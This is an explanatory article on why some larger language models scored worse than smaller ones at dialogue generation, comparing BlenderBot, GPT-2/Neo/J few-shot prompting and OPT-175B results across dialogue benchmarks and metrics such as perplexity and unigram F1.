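# Why some larger few-shot language models do worse than smaller ones at dialogue generation

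## Few-shot prompting, dialogue benchmarks and inverse scaling

Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, found that people preferred their chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters to a related one with 9.4 billion. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) of a text from everything before it. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve those predictions. More parameters usually bring better predictions, and better predictions usually bring better results on the tasks people use the model for. Dialogue generation, the task of writing the next reply in a conversation, mostly follows this pattern. Exceptions like this one are hard to interpret because models of different sizes often differ in other ways.

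The effect of size is easiest to isolate within a model family, a set of models of different sizes that share the same design, data and training recipe. *Few-Shot Bot* (Madotto, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested seven models on dialogue tasks: four sizes of GPT-2 (0.1 to 1.6 billion parameters), two of GPT-Neo (1.3 and 2.7 billion) and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The four GPT-2 models form a family. GPT-Neo and GPT-J were trained on a different text collection, The Pile, and accept inputs twice as long. Comparing the largest GPT-2 with GPT-J therefore changes the training data and maximum input length as well as the size.

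### Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue whatever text it receives. Few-shot prompting uses this to get replies out of it: the user puts a few worked examples in the input and leaves the last one unfinished. A complete prompt with one example might read:

> A friend writes, "I passed my driving test today!" Sam replies, "Well done! Was it your first try?" A friend writes, "My dog has been ill all week." Sam replies,

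The prompt stops at the comma and the model carries on from there, perhaps with a question about the dog. The exchange about the driving test is a demonstration, or shot, so this is a one-shot prompt. Without it the prompt would be zero-shot. Madotto and colleagues write the general case as

$$P(Y) = \prod_{i} P_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i}, X, \text{Prompt}_k)$$

where $X$ is the conversation so far, $Y$ is the reply with tokens $y_i$, $\text{Prompt}_k$ is the text of the $k$ demonstrations and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The demonstrations affect the reply only because the model reads them. Nothing changes $\theta$.

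The number of demonstrations a prompt can hold is limited by how many tokens the model accepts, which is 1,024 for the GPT-2 models and 2,048 for the other three. Madotto and colleagues could fit up to 7 demonstrations for GPT-2 and 17 for the others on a benchmark of short conversations, but only 2 and 4 on one where each demonstration also includes text from Wikipedia. A comparison that gives every model as many demonstrations as will fit therefore varies the number of demonstrations along with model size.

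Fine-tuning does change the parameters. Researchers train an existing model further on example conversations, raising the probability it assigns to the replies that people wrote. Some methods update every weight, while others add a small set of new weights and leave the original ones unchanged. Roller and colleagues fine-tuned both of the chatbots in the opening example, so their result shows a larger model doing worse at dialogue, but not a larger few-shot model doing worse.

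### Four dialogue benchmarks

Most dialogue benchmarks are collections of conversations between people. A researcher gives the model the part of a conversation before one speaker's turn, then compares the model's reply with the one that speaker wrote. Research on model size repeatedly uses four of these collections.

To build PersonaChat, Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018, *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*) had online workers write 1,155 personas, each a handful of sentences such as "I am an artist" or "I have four children". They then paired workers up, gave each one a persona and asked them to get to know each other, which produced 10,907 conversations. In the usual version of the task, the model receives one speaker's persona and the conversation so far, and must write that speaker's next message. The 2018 ConvAI2 competition reused this material with a hidden test set built on 100 new personas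 (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019, *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*), so "PersonaChat" and "ConvAI2" refer to nearly the same data.

Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) introduced Empathetic Dialogues in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*. The dataset has about 25,000 conversations in which one person describes an emotional situation and the other listens and responds. The model writes the listener's replies. Each conversation has one of 32 emotion labels, but in the setup of *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2020), the model sees only the conversation so far at test time, not the label. This history is short, averaging about two messages, and the listener's reply averages 13.5 tokens. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024) also withholds the label, as well as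 the written description of the situation behind each conversation.

A model can do well on either of these without knowing much about the world. The other two benchmarks test knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which the model should base its reply on a supplied text.

Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) gave the speakers in *Wizard of Wikipedia* unequal roles. The apprentice is curious about a topic, and the wizard is supposed to know about it. Before each of the wizard's turns, a search system retrieves Wikipedia passages. The wizard picks the most relevant sentence, or none, and writes a reply that uses it without just repeating it. The dataset has 22,311 conversations on 1,365 topics, and part of the test set covers 58 topics absent from the training data.

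The model plays the wizard, but what it receives differs between studies. Some require it to find its own passages in Wikipedia. Others, including Madotto and colleagues, give it the "gold" knowledge, which is the sentence the human wizard picked, so they test writing separately from searching. Roller and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models on the conversations alone, without the Wikipedia text. A Wizard of Wikipedia score is hard to interpret without knowing which of these tasks the model was given.

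Wizard of the Internet keeps the apprentice and wizard roles but replaces Wikipedia with a search engine. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021), the apprentice chose an interest, such as tennis, and the wizard typed search queries, clicked on useful sentences and replied. The dataset contains 9,633 conversations. The model again writes the wizard's replies. In the full version, it must first write a search query. In the few-shot version that Madotto and colleagues ran, it is given the sentences the wizard clicked on, plus some persona lines. Wizards used the search results only about 80% of the time, so some of the human replies have no source text.

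### How studies score the replies

Perplexity does not require the model to write anything. It measures how poorly the model predicts the human reply, token by token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i}, x)\right)$$

Here $w_1, \dots, w_m$ are the tokens of the human reply and $x$ is the model's input. If the reply has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely ones. Lower perplexity is better. The ConvAI2 report omits the minus sign and the exponential from the formula, but its winning score of 16.28 only makes sense with them. *TransferTransfo* (2019), a paper on a chatbot for that competition, describes the same measurement in words.

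Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens. Roller and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the perplexity of their 90-million-parameter model with those of their 2.7- and 9.4-billion-parameter models. The two larger models share a vocabulary, but the smallest uses a different one.

Unigram F1 does look at what the model writes. Precision is the fraction of words in the model's reply that also occur in the human reply, the reference. Recall is the fraction of words in the reference that occur in the model's reply. F1 combines them:

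$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the reference is "I walk my dog past our school every single morning" and the reply is "I drive my kids to our school almost every morning", each has ten words and they share six (I, my, our, school, every, morning). Precision and recall are both 0.6, so F1 is 0.60, even though the two people are doing different things. If the reply ran to 20 words and shared only those six, precision would drop to 0.3 and F1 to 0.40. Papers often multiply the score by 100. Common words can account for much of the score. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues found that sending one fixed, meaningless string of frequent words as every reply scored 19.6, just above the best competitor's 19.5.

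*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) introduced Knowledge F1 (KF1), which is calculated like F1 but measures word overlap between the model's reply and the source text that the human used. On the paper's Wizard of Wikipedia validation data, a system that copied the gold source sentence every time would get a KF1 of 100 but an F1 of 35.9, because people word their replies differently from an encyclopedia. Komeili and colleagues note that a model can raise one score while lowering the other, and they want a good model to score fairly high on both.

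Word overlap doesn't measure whether a reply follows from its source. For example, "Henry never managed Monaco" shares many words with a sentence stating that he did. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Learning for Generation*, Xu, Patwary and colleagues (2022) used an entailment score instead. They gave a separate classifier the gold knowledge and the conversation so far, and had it predict whether each reply follows from them. The score is the share of replies that the classifier predicts do follow. Classifier errors therefore affect the score, and harmless small talk can lower it when nothing in the evidence supports the reply.

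The last measure is human preference. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) have a judge read two whole conversations side by side, focus on one speaker in each and choose between those speakers. The wording of the question matters, so they tried several versions and kept the ones on which judges agreed most. For engagingness, they kept "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", which had 87.5% agreement in a trial where one speaker was clearly better. Judges in the opening example were answering this question when they preferred the smaller chatbot. The result is a win rate, and a binomial test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if judges had no real preference. A 55% win rate could easily be due to luck over 100 comparisons, but almost certainly not over 1,000.

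These measures can rank the same two models differently, since a model may predict human replies well and still write replies that people find dull.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A reply is faithful if the source the model received supports it, and factual if it is true, whatever the source contains. A reply can have either property without the other.

In a conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, one of Shuster and colleagues' models replied that he was the current manager of the French club Monaco. He had been when they collected their copy of Wikipedia, but he had left by the time they wrote the paper, so the reply was faithful to the source but no longer factual. Now suppose the source says only that Henry manages Monaco, and the model replies that he won the World Cup with France in 1998. This reply is factual but unfaithful, because it is true but not in the source. The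 model would have drawn it from parametric knowledge, which is what it retains from training rather than what it reads in its input.

The entailment score measures faithfulness to the source, and KF1 is a rough proxy for use of the source. Neither checks whether the source is correct. When Shuster and colleagues had human judges mark "hallucination", they asked whether some of the reply was factually incorrect. A larger model that adds more correct facts of its own could therefore do worse on the entailment score and KF1 but better with the human judges.

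### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task falls as models get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find examples, with both zero-shot and few-shot tasks, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions. They define the term slightly differently, as performance on the task getting worse while the loss on the original training objective gets better. That loss is the exponent in the perplexity formula, including the minus sign. "Larger" in their paper also means more training compute, which can come from more parameters or more data.

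Other papers use the term "inverse scaling" more broadly. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) applies it to any scaling factor, including how much computation a model spends on an answer, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes cases where larger models develop stronger biases. For comparisons between dialogue models, the relevant factor is the number of parameters.

Newer models also show the effect. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it within the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. On the affected problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41–54%. These problems make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark and test areas such as mathematics and reading comprehension, not dialogue. Because the Llama scores cover only problems selected for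 showing the reversal, they indicate how large it is on those problems, not how larger models perform overall.

Performance that falls with model size can rise again in still larger models, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 prize-winning tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, six became U-shaped, and one improved steadily with size. On many of the U-shaped tasks, however, the largest model still did no better than the smallest. McKenzie and colleagues also found the reverse pattern, inverted-U scaling, in which performance rises first and then falls.

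All of these terms describe how performance changes across several model sizes. If a study compares only one small model with one large one, a drop in performance fits steady inverse scaling, the left side of a U or the right side of an inverted U equally well. If the models come from different families, size may not be the cause of the drop.

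## The reported cases and what each one compared

In several reported cases, a larger dialogue model did worse than a smaller one. One is Roller and colleagues' comparison of two BlenderBot chatbots. In most of the others, the smaller model had been fine-tuned on conversations and the larger one had not, which gave the smaller model an advantage unrelated to size. The two BlenderBot models were trained in nearly the same way, so their result is the hardest to attribute to something other than size.

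### BlenderBot with 2.7 and 9.4 billion parameters

Both BlenderBot models are encoder-decoders: one stack of layers (the encoder) processes the conversation and another (the decoder) generates the reply. The larger model has 4 encoder layers and 32 decoder layers, compared with 2 and 24 in the smaller one, and each of its layers is wider. Roller and colleagues trained both models on the same 1.5 billion Reddit comments, using the same batch size and about 200,000 updates. They then fine-tuned both on ConvAI2, Empathetic Dialogues, Wizard of Wikipedia and Blended Skill Talk, whose conversations combine the skills of the other three datasets.

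The larger model was better at predicting what people wrote on all four:

| Perplexity after fine-tuning (lower is better) | 2.7B | 9.4B |
|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 8.74 | 8.36 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 8.78 | 8.61 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 8.32 | 7.81 |
| Blended Skill Talk | 10.08 | 9.57 |

These improvements are small, averaging about 4%, but they all favor the larger model. Human judges preferred the smaller one. Crowdworkers held 100 conversations with each model, opening with "Hi!" and continuing for at least 14 turns. Judges then compared these conversations with published logs from Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot from Google, and said whom they would rather talk to for a long time. They chose the 2.7B BlenderBot over Meena 75% of the time and the 9.4B BlenderBot over Meena 67% of the time. Roller and colleagues checked this by comparing their two models directly, and the smaller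 one won 56% of the time.

They don't report the number of direct comparisons or a significance test, so we can't tell how easily chance could have produced the 56%. The Meena comparison makes that result somewhat more believable, but the evaluation method lets researchers reuse old conversations, so both results may depend on the same 100 conversations per model.

When judges were asked which speaker sounded more human, the larger model did about as well as the smaller one. The 9.4B model beat Meena 66% of the time, and the 2.7B model beat it 65% of the time. Judges also compared the chatbots' conversations with conversations between two people. They found the 2.7B model more engaging than the humans 49% of the time and the 9.4B model 45% of the time, and neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

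A BlenderBot with 90 million parameters also beat Meena on engagingness, 61% of the time. In order of size, the three win rates are 61%, 75% and 67%. Only the two larger models are comparable, though the three rates together look like inverted-U scaling. The smallest model has its own vocabulary, learned from a less filtered version of the Reddit data and went through 14 times as many updates.

Even that comparison has a weakness. Roller and colleagues used the same decoding settings for both models, but chose them by testing only the 2.7B model. Decoding turns a model's probabilities into a reply. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several partial replies going and returns the one with the best overall score. Roller and colleagues used beam search with ten partial replies, required replies to be at least 20 tokens long, and blocked the model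 from repeating any three-token sequence.

The choice of settings had a large effect. In one of these tests, judges preferred the 2.7B model with the 20-token minimum over the same model without it by 83% to 17%. Without a minimum length, the 2.7B model only tied with Meena. Six versions of the 2.7B chatbot, including some with different training or added retrieval, had win rates against Meena of 50% to 75% on engagingness. The 9.4B model's 67% falls inside that range. With settings chosen for it, the larger model could quite possibly have caught up, but Roller and colleagues don't report trying any. They offer no explanation for the result and leave it to future work.

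### Few-Shot Bot and its seven prompted models

Madotto and colleagues tested seven models using few-shot prompting alone. They ran each test three times with different demonstrations and averaged the scores. Every model used greedy decoding, with a limit of 150 tokens per reply. The budget didn't allow for human judges, so all the results are automatic scores.

The paper's summary table has ten rows for reply writing, and nine mark larger models as better, including those for PersonaChat, Empathetic Dialogues and Wizard of Wikipedia. The exception is Wizard of the Internet, where the paper's text contradicts the table. The text describes the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J as consistently better than the smaller models in all the experiments, and names GPT-J with one demonstration as the best performer on that dataset.

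Both could be right if GPT-J came first but the six smaller models were out of order. The mark in the table could also be a slip. The printed scores can't settle the question because they cover only GPT-J for this dataset, and the other models appear only in a plot. Madotto and colleagues released the generated replies and the script that draws the plots, so anyone could rescore the replies to check. Without that check, Wizard of the Internet can't count as evidence for or against a larger prompted model doing worse.

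The nine rows where size helped are hard to interpret too, because the seven models come from different families. One of the paper's side experiments shows how much this matters. The full Few-Shot Bot has a separate prompt for each kind of conversation, such as small talk or giving directions, and must choose which to use. It does this by calculating how probable the current conversation $X$ is after each prompt, and picking the prompt that gives the highest probability:

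$$y^* = \underset{y}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P_\theta(X \mid \text{Prompt}_k^{\,y})$$

Here $y$ ranges over 16 kinds of conversation, and each prompt holds $k$ example dialogues. With six examples per prompt, the models chose correctly this often:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1B | 69.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3B | 68.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.8B | 72.0% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6B | 62.2% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3B | 72.7% |
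| GPT-Neo | 2.7B | 75.6% |
| GPT-J | 6B | 78.2% |

Larger models tend to do better across the whole table, as Madotto and colleagues note. Among the GPT-2 models, though, the largest did worst, scoring almost 10 points below the 0.8B model. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters beat the slightly larger GPT-2 by more than 10 points, so something other than size made a big difference. The Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-Neo and GPT-J, is an obvious candidate. If the reply-writing results behave similarly, part of the apparent benefit of size comes from newer training data.

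The GPT-2 rows are the only printed scores in the paper that compare several prompted models of one family. They show a larger model scoring below smaller ones with the same prompts, but the task is to choose among 16 labels, not to write a reply. As model size increases, accuracy dips slightly, rises, and then drops sharply at the largest model.

A few of the paper's other scores seem to favour the smaller model, but the number of demonstrations varies between them. In one task, the model tracks what a customer has asked a booking system for, and the score is the percentage of turns at which its record is entirely correct. GPT-Neo 2.7B scored 9.8 with two demonstrations, while the larger GPT-J scored 7.8 with one and 13.9 with five.

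In another task, the model looks for a path through a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, to find something relevant to say next. GPT-Neo 2.7B found the right path on its first try 6.9% of the time with two demonstrations, and GPT-J did so 6.1% of the time with one. This gap is harder to dismiss because Madotto and colleagues tried up to five demonstrations and still list 6.9% as the best result of any prompted model. They found that larger models did better on this task only when the prompt had a single demonstration. This task, too, tests how well a model looks up facts for a reply rather than how well it writes one.

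The paper's clearest examples of a large prompted model losing at reply writing come from comparisons with fine-tuned models. On Wizard of the Internet, GPT-J with two demonstrations lost to models that had trained on the whole dataset:

| Model | Parameters | Unigram F1 | KF1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.4B | 25.4 | 23.1 | 10.6 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.8B | 25.7 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
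| BlenderBot, fine-tuned | 0.4B | 22.0 | 22.8 | 9.2 |
| BlenderBot, fine-tuned | 2.7B | 21.7 | 23.3 | 8.1 |
| GPT-J, two demonstrations | 6B | 15.8 | 12.2 | 14.5 |

BART has one-fifteenth as many parameters as GPT-J, yet its F1 is almost 10 points higher and its KF1 is nearly double. This gap is only weak evidence about the effect of size, because GPT-J was given two example conversations while BART was given thousands. Madotto and colleagues also point out that the best fine-tuned models for these datasets used beam search or other decoding strategies, while they used greedy decoding for their own because beam search needed too much memory.

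The two BlenderBot rows contain a much smaller reversal. The 2.7B version scores 0.3 points lower than the 0.4B version on F1, but it is better on KF1 and perplexity. A difference that small, on one measure out of three, is weak evidence that the larger model is worse.

GPT-J's gap to the best fine-tuned model varied widely by task. Its F1 was about 3 points lower on PersonaChat, 1.5 points lower on Empathetic Dialogues and 1.3 points lower on DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. The gap was widest, at 14.7 points, on Wizard of Wikipedia, where the model had to work a supplied text into its reply, even though GPT-J received the correct Wikipedia sentence each time.

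In another prompted comparison from the same year, the larger model did better. Reed, Li and colleagues (2021) used GPT-Neo and Jurassic-1, a family from AI21 Labs with up to 178 billion parameters, to write replies for Athena, a chatbot built for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. The prompts held 2, 3 or 10 demonstrations, and the models had to express given facts about films, music, television, sports or video games. With 10 demonstrations, Jurassic-1 was significantly better for coherence and for conveying the facts accurately. GPT-Neo's performance dropped sharply when it had only two demonstrations, both from a different subject area. Because the two models come from different families, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size any better than the Few-Shot Bot results do.

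### OPT-175B without demonstrations

Both of the remaining cases involve OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta. It is decoder-only, meaning that a single stack of layers both processes the input and generates the continuation. In its first dialogue tests, reported in *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) gave it no demonstrations, only the conversation with the speakers labelled "Person 1:" and "Person 2:". They compared it with three 2.7-billion-parameter models. One, called Reddit 2.7B, is BlenderBot before fine-tuning. The other two, BlenderBot itself and a similar model called R2C2 BlenderBot, are fine-tuned.

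| Unigram F1 (higher is better) | Reddit 2.7B | BlenderBot | R2C2 BlenderBot | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 12.6 | 18.3 | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 13.3 | 18.9 | 19.8 | 15.2 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 13.5 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 14.9 |
| Blended Skill Talk | 13.3 | 17.8 | 18.6 | 16.2 |
| Wizard of the Internet | 12.4 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 14.7 |

OPT-175B beat Reddit 2.7B on all five datasets. It lost to R2C2 BlenderBot on all five and to BlenderBot on every dataset except ConvAI2, where it was ahead by 0.2 points.

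In the table, fine-tuning raised the 2.7B model's score on Empathetic Dialogues from 13.5 to 19.2. Replacing it with OPT-175B, which is 65 times as large, raised the score only to 14.9. On ConvAI2, the two changes helped about equally. Switching to OPT-175B changed more than size, since that model was also trained on different text, including books, news and parts of The Pile as well as Reddit conversations.

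Decoding was different as well. OPT-175B used greedy decoding and stopped after at most 32 tokens, while the other models used BlenderBot's generation settings. This could affect F1 but not perplexity, which involves no writing, so the perplexity scores are a useful check:

| Perplexity (lower is better) | Reddit 2.7B | BlenderBot | R2C2 BlenderBot | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | 18.9 | 10.2 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
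| Wizard of Wikipedia | 21.0 | 12.5 | 12.4 | 13.3 |
| Empathetic Dialogues | 11.6 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.3 |
| Blended Skill Talk | 17.4 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| Wizard of the Internet | 18.0 | 14.7 | 14.6 | 12.0 |

(The BlenderBot figures are higher than those in Roller and colleagues' own results because Zhang and colleagues converted every score to the tokens that GPT-2 uses.)

The fine-tuned models were still ahead on the first four datasets, so decoding can't fully explain OPT-175B's losses there. BlenderBot had trained on those four datasets, but none of the models had trained on Wizard of the Internet, where OPT-175B had the best perplexity by a clear margin. This result would be expected if the smaller models' advantage came mostly from training on the same kind of conversation. OPT-175B still had a lower F1 than the fine-tuned models on Wizard of the Internet, which may be partly due to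 the decoding settings.

OPT-175B did so well on ConvAI2 that the researchers suspected it had seen the dataset during training. They searched the training text for the dataset's first conversation and found no match. They also ran the model on the competition's hidden test set, which has never been public, and got nearly identical scores (a perplexity of 10.7 and an F1 of 18.5). So OPT-175B probably didn't match BlenderBot on ConvAI2 by memorising test conversations.

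Zhang and colleagues ran the dialogue tests only on the largest OPT model, although the family starts at 125 million parameters. Running the same tests on several sizes would have shown the effect of size with the training data and decoding held constant.

### SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3

Later the same year, in *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested few-shot OPT-175B in dialogue as a baseline for their new chatbot. Crowdworkers chose one of two tasks drawn from a pool of about 1,000 and asked the chatbot to help with it over several turns. They marked each reply as good or not, said what was wrong with the bad ones, and rated the whole conversation at the end.

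| Model | Parameters | Good replies | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, no demonstrations | 175B | 31.0% | 2.67 |
| OPT-175B, few-shot | 175B | 43.0% | 3.19 |
| SeeKeR, fine-tuned | 3B | 49.3% | 3.52 |
| BlenderBot 3, fine-tuned | 175B | 64.8% | 4.08 |

SeeKeR is a chatbot that writes a search query, picks out useful information from the results and then writes its reply. With 3 billion parameters, it beat few-shot OPT-175B by 6.3 percentage points. Of the cases here, this one looks most like the usual form of the puzzle, because a much larger few-shot model clearly lost to a small one in real conversations with human judges.

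Shuster and colleagues gave OPT-175B demonstrations of each step in a similar process, including the search, so internet access doesn't explain its loss. Crowdworkers blamed the search query for 8.0% of its replies, compared with 11.9% of SeeKeR's. But they blamed the search results or their use for 18.5% of OPT-175B's replies and 12.5% of SeeKeR's, and the wording of the final response for 15.4% and 13.2%, respectively. The few-shot model seems to have chosen its searches well but had trouble using the results, much as GPT-J did with the Wikipedia sentences.

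Fine-tuning is a much better explanation. Shuster and colleagues made BlenderBot 3 by fine-tuning OPT-175B on around 20 datasets of conversations and questions. It gave good replies 64.8% of the time, 21.8 points more than few-shot OPT-175B, which is the same size. That difference is more than three times the gap between few-shot OPT-175B and SeeKeR.

BlenderBot 3 had an advantage over the SeeKeR model in the table because its training data included conversations from the same kind of task, with corrections from crowdworkers. When researchers gave SeeKeR similar corrections, its share of good replies rose from 49.3% to 56.7%. A method that also learned from workers' good-or-bad ratings raised it to 59.1%. The 175B BlenderBot 3 still led, but by 6 to 8 points instead of 15.

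Shuster and colleagues made a closer comparison between two sizes of BlenderBot 3. They fine-tuned the 3B and 175B versions in the same way, then had crowdworkers hold 100 short conversations with each and mark around 800 replies per model.

| | BlenderBot 3, 3B | BlenderBot 3, 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 80.6% | 85.8% |
| Knowledgeable | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| Factually incorrect | 3.3% | 2.1% |
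| Engaging | 89.0% | 88.1% |
| Knowledgeable and engaging | 38.6% | 39.0% |
| Final rating | 4.27 | 4.45 |

When both models had the same fine-tuning, the reversal disappeared. The larger model was more consistent, made fewer factual errors and got a higher final rating. The 3B model was ahead only on engagingness, by 0.9 points, which could easily be chance with 800 replies each. The larger model's advantage was surprisingly small given that it had 58 times as many parameters, and the two were practically level on showing knowledge.

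The 175B model did worse than the 3B model in one safety test. Shuster and colleagues sent both models four kinds of message before adding any safety filters, and counted the replies that at least one of three automatic tools flagged as unsafe. The 175B model had fewer flagged replies for three kinds of message. For the fourth, unsafe messages that people had written to provoke a bad answer, the tools flagged 27.8% of the 175B model's replies and 21.7% of the 3B model's. Members of the public who used the two chatbots online rarely flagged messages from either as rude or inappropriate, but they flagged a larger share of the 175B model's (0.16% against 0.04%). They also liked a slightly larger share of its messages (4.0% against 3.4%). Shuster and colleagues warn that they collected the two sets of user feedback at different times, so the figures may not be comparable.

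Even these two models differ in more than size. The 3B version is an encoder-decoder built on R2C2, and the 175B version uses the decoder-only OPT. Their training text only partly overlaps, with about 100 billion tokens for R2C2 and 180 billion for OPT. They also handle stored memories of earlier conversations differently. Shuster and colleagues released a 30B version built on OPT but left it out of these human evaluations, where it would have made a much cleaner comparison with the 175B model.

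### What each comparison held constant

The table below puts the comparisons that isolate size best at the top.

| Comparison | Result | Held constant | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot, 2.7B and 9.4B | Smaller more engaging (56%), larger better on perplexity | Family, fine-tuning, decoding | Decoding settings chosen on the 2.7B model |
| GPT-2, 0.1B to 1.6B, choosing a prompt | Largest did worst | Family, number of demonstrations, no fine-tuning | Nothing major, but the models wrote no replies |
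| BlenderBot 3, 3B and 175B | Larger rated higher, about equal on engagingness | Fine-tuning, steps for producing a reply | Family, original training data |
| GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, 0.1B to 6B, writing replies | Larger better on nine of ten tasks, one unclear | Decoding, no fine-tuning | Family, training data, sometimes number of demonstrations |
| GPT-Neo and Jurassic-1 | Jurassic-1 better with 10 demonstrations | Task, no fine-tuning | Family, training data |
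| Reddit 2.7B and OPT-175B | Larger better on all five datasets | Test data, no fine-tuning | Family, training data, decoding |
| BlenderBot 2.7B and OPT-175B | Smaller had higher F1 on four of five datasets | Test data | Family, training data, fine-tuning, decoding |
| BART 0.4B and few-shot GPT-J 6B | Smaller had higher F1 (25.4 against 15.8) | Test data | Family, training data, fine-tuning, prompt |
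| SeeKeR 3B and few-shot OPT-175B | Smaller gave more good replies (49.3% against 43.0%) | Type of conversation, access to search | Family, training data, fine-tuning, prompt |

None of these comparisons shows a larger few-shot model writing worse replies than a smaller one from the same family with the same prompt and decoding. Whenever a larger few-shot model wrote clearly worse replies, the smaller model was fine-tuned and came from another family. When neither model was fine-tuned, the larger one nearly always wrote better replies, though the two usually had different training data too.

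Neither of the two closest candidates is an exact match. BlenderBot tests dialogue generation with a well-matched pair of models, but both are fine-tuned. The GPT-2 models are prompted and come from one family, but they were tested on choosing a label. Wizard of the Internet might provide a third candidate if someone rescores the Few-Shot Bot replies. Xu and colleagues' falling entailment scores on Wizard of Wikipedia are also relevant, although they measure faithfulness to the source rather than the overall quality of the replies.

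All of these models date from 2022 or earlier. They are a poor guide to how often the effect occurs in newer families, whose developers usually fine-tune every size before release.

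## Checking whether the scoring method produced the result

In many of the cases described so far, the larger model scored lower on unigram F1, which measures how many words a reply shares with one human reply. A larger model can score lower without writing worse replies because, as Madotto and colleagues point out, a good reply may share no words with the one in the dataset.

### Why perplexity and F1 can disagree

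Perplexity depends on the probability a model gives to the human reply, while F1 scores the single reply the model produces, regardless of that probability.

Suppose someone asks "How was your weekend?" and the human reply in the dataset is "Great, I went hiking." Model A gives that reply a probability of 10%, but gives 30% to "Not bad, what about yours?" Model B gives the human reply only 5% and spreads the rest over thousands of other replies, none above 1%. If each model outputs its most probable reply, Model B reproduces the human reply and gets an F1 of 1, while Model A's reply shares no words with it and gets 0. But Model A has the better perplexity, because it gave the human reply twice the probability.

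Perplexity and F1 conflict less sharply in real models. When Komeili and colleagues gave two fine-tuned BlenderBot models the correct source text to use in their replies on Wizard of the Internet, the 2.7B model had better perplexity than the 0.4B model but an F1 0.3 points lower. Both used the same decoding settings, so those can't explain the lower F1. Without the source text, the reversal disappeared and the larger model did better on both measures, with a perplexity of 9.9 against 13.4 and an F1 of 18.0 against 17.3.

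Whether OPT-175B outscored the 2.7B BlenderBot depended on the measure. OPT-175B led only on perplexity for Wizard of the Internet and only on F1 for ConvAI2.

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Meena, reports that perplexity correlated strongly with human ratings of whether replies were sensible and specific. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) adds F1 in some experiments because perplexity alone is a poor measure of the text a model generates.

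Reply length and decoding can affect F1 but can't affect perplexity, so they are the first things to check when a larger model has better perplexity but worse F1 than a smaller one. If the larger model is worse on both, reply length and decoding are less likely to be the whole explanation.

Madotto and colleagues suggest that better decoding could improve GPT-J's replies, because its perplexity was close to that of the best fine-tuned models. On Wizard of Wikipedia, GPT-J had a perplexity of 9.5 against 8.3 for the best model, but an F1 of 23.7 against 38.4. However, the two models use different vocabularies, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable, which weakens the argument.

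### How reply length changes F1

If a reply has $r$ words, the reference has $h$ words and they share $c$, the F1 formula simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{r + h}$$

If the reference has 10 words, a 10-word reply containing 6 of them scores 12/20, or 0.60. A 30-word reply containing 8 of them scores 16/40, or 0.40, even though it includes more of the reference. A 30-word reply containing all 10 would still score only 0.50. Very short replies lose points too. A 3-word reply scores 0.46 even if all its words are in the reference.

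A larger model that tends to write more can therefore fall behind on F1 with no loss of quality. Human judges may even prefer the longer replies. Roller and colleagues had their 2.7B BlenderBot talk to itself under different minimum lengths, then asked judges to compare these conversations with ones that had no minimum:

| Minimum reply length | Preferred over no minimum |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% |
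| 10 tokens | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 83% |
| 40 tokens | 82% |

In conversations with people, the model's replies averaged 9.5 tokens without a minimum length and 21.3 with the 20-token minimum. People talking to each other averaged 18.0 tokens per reply.

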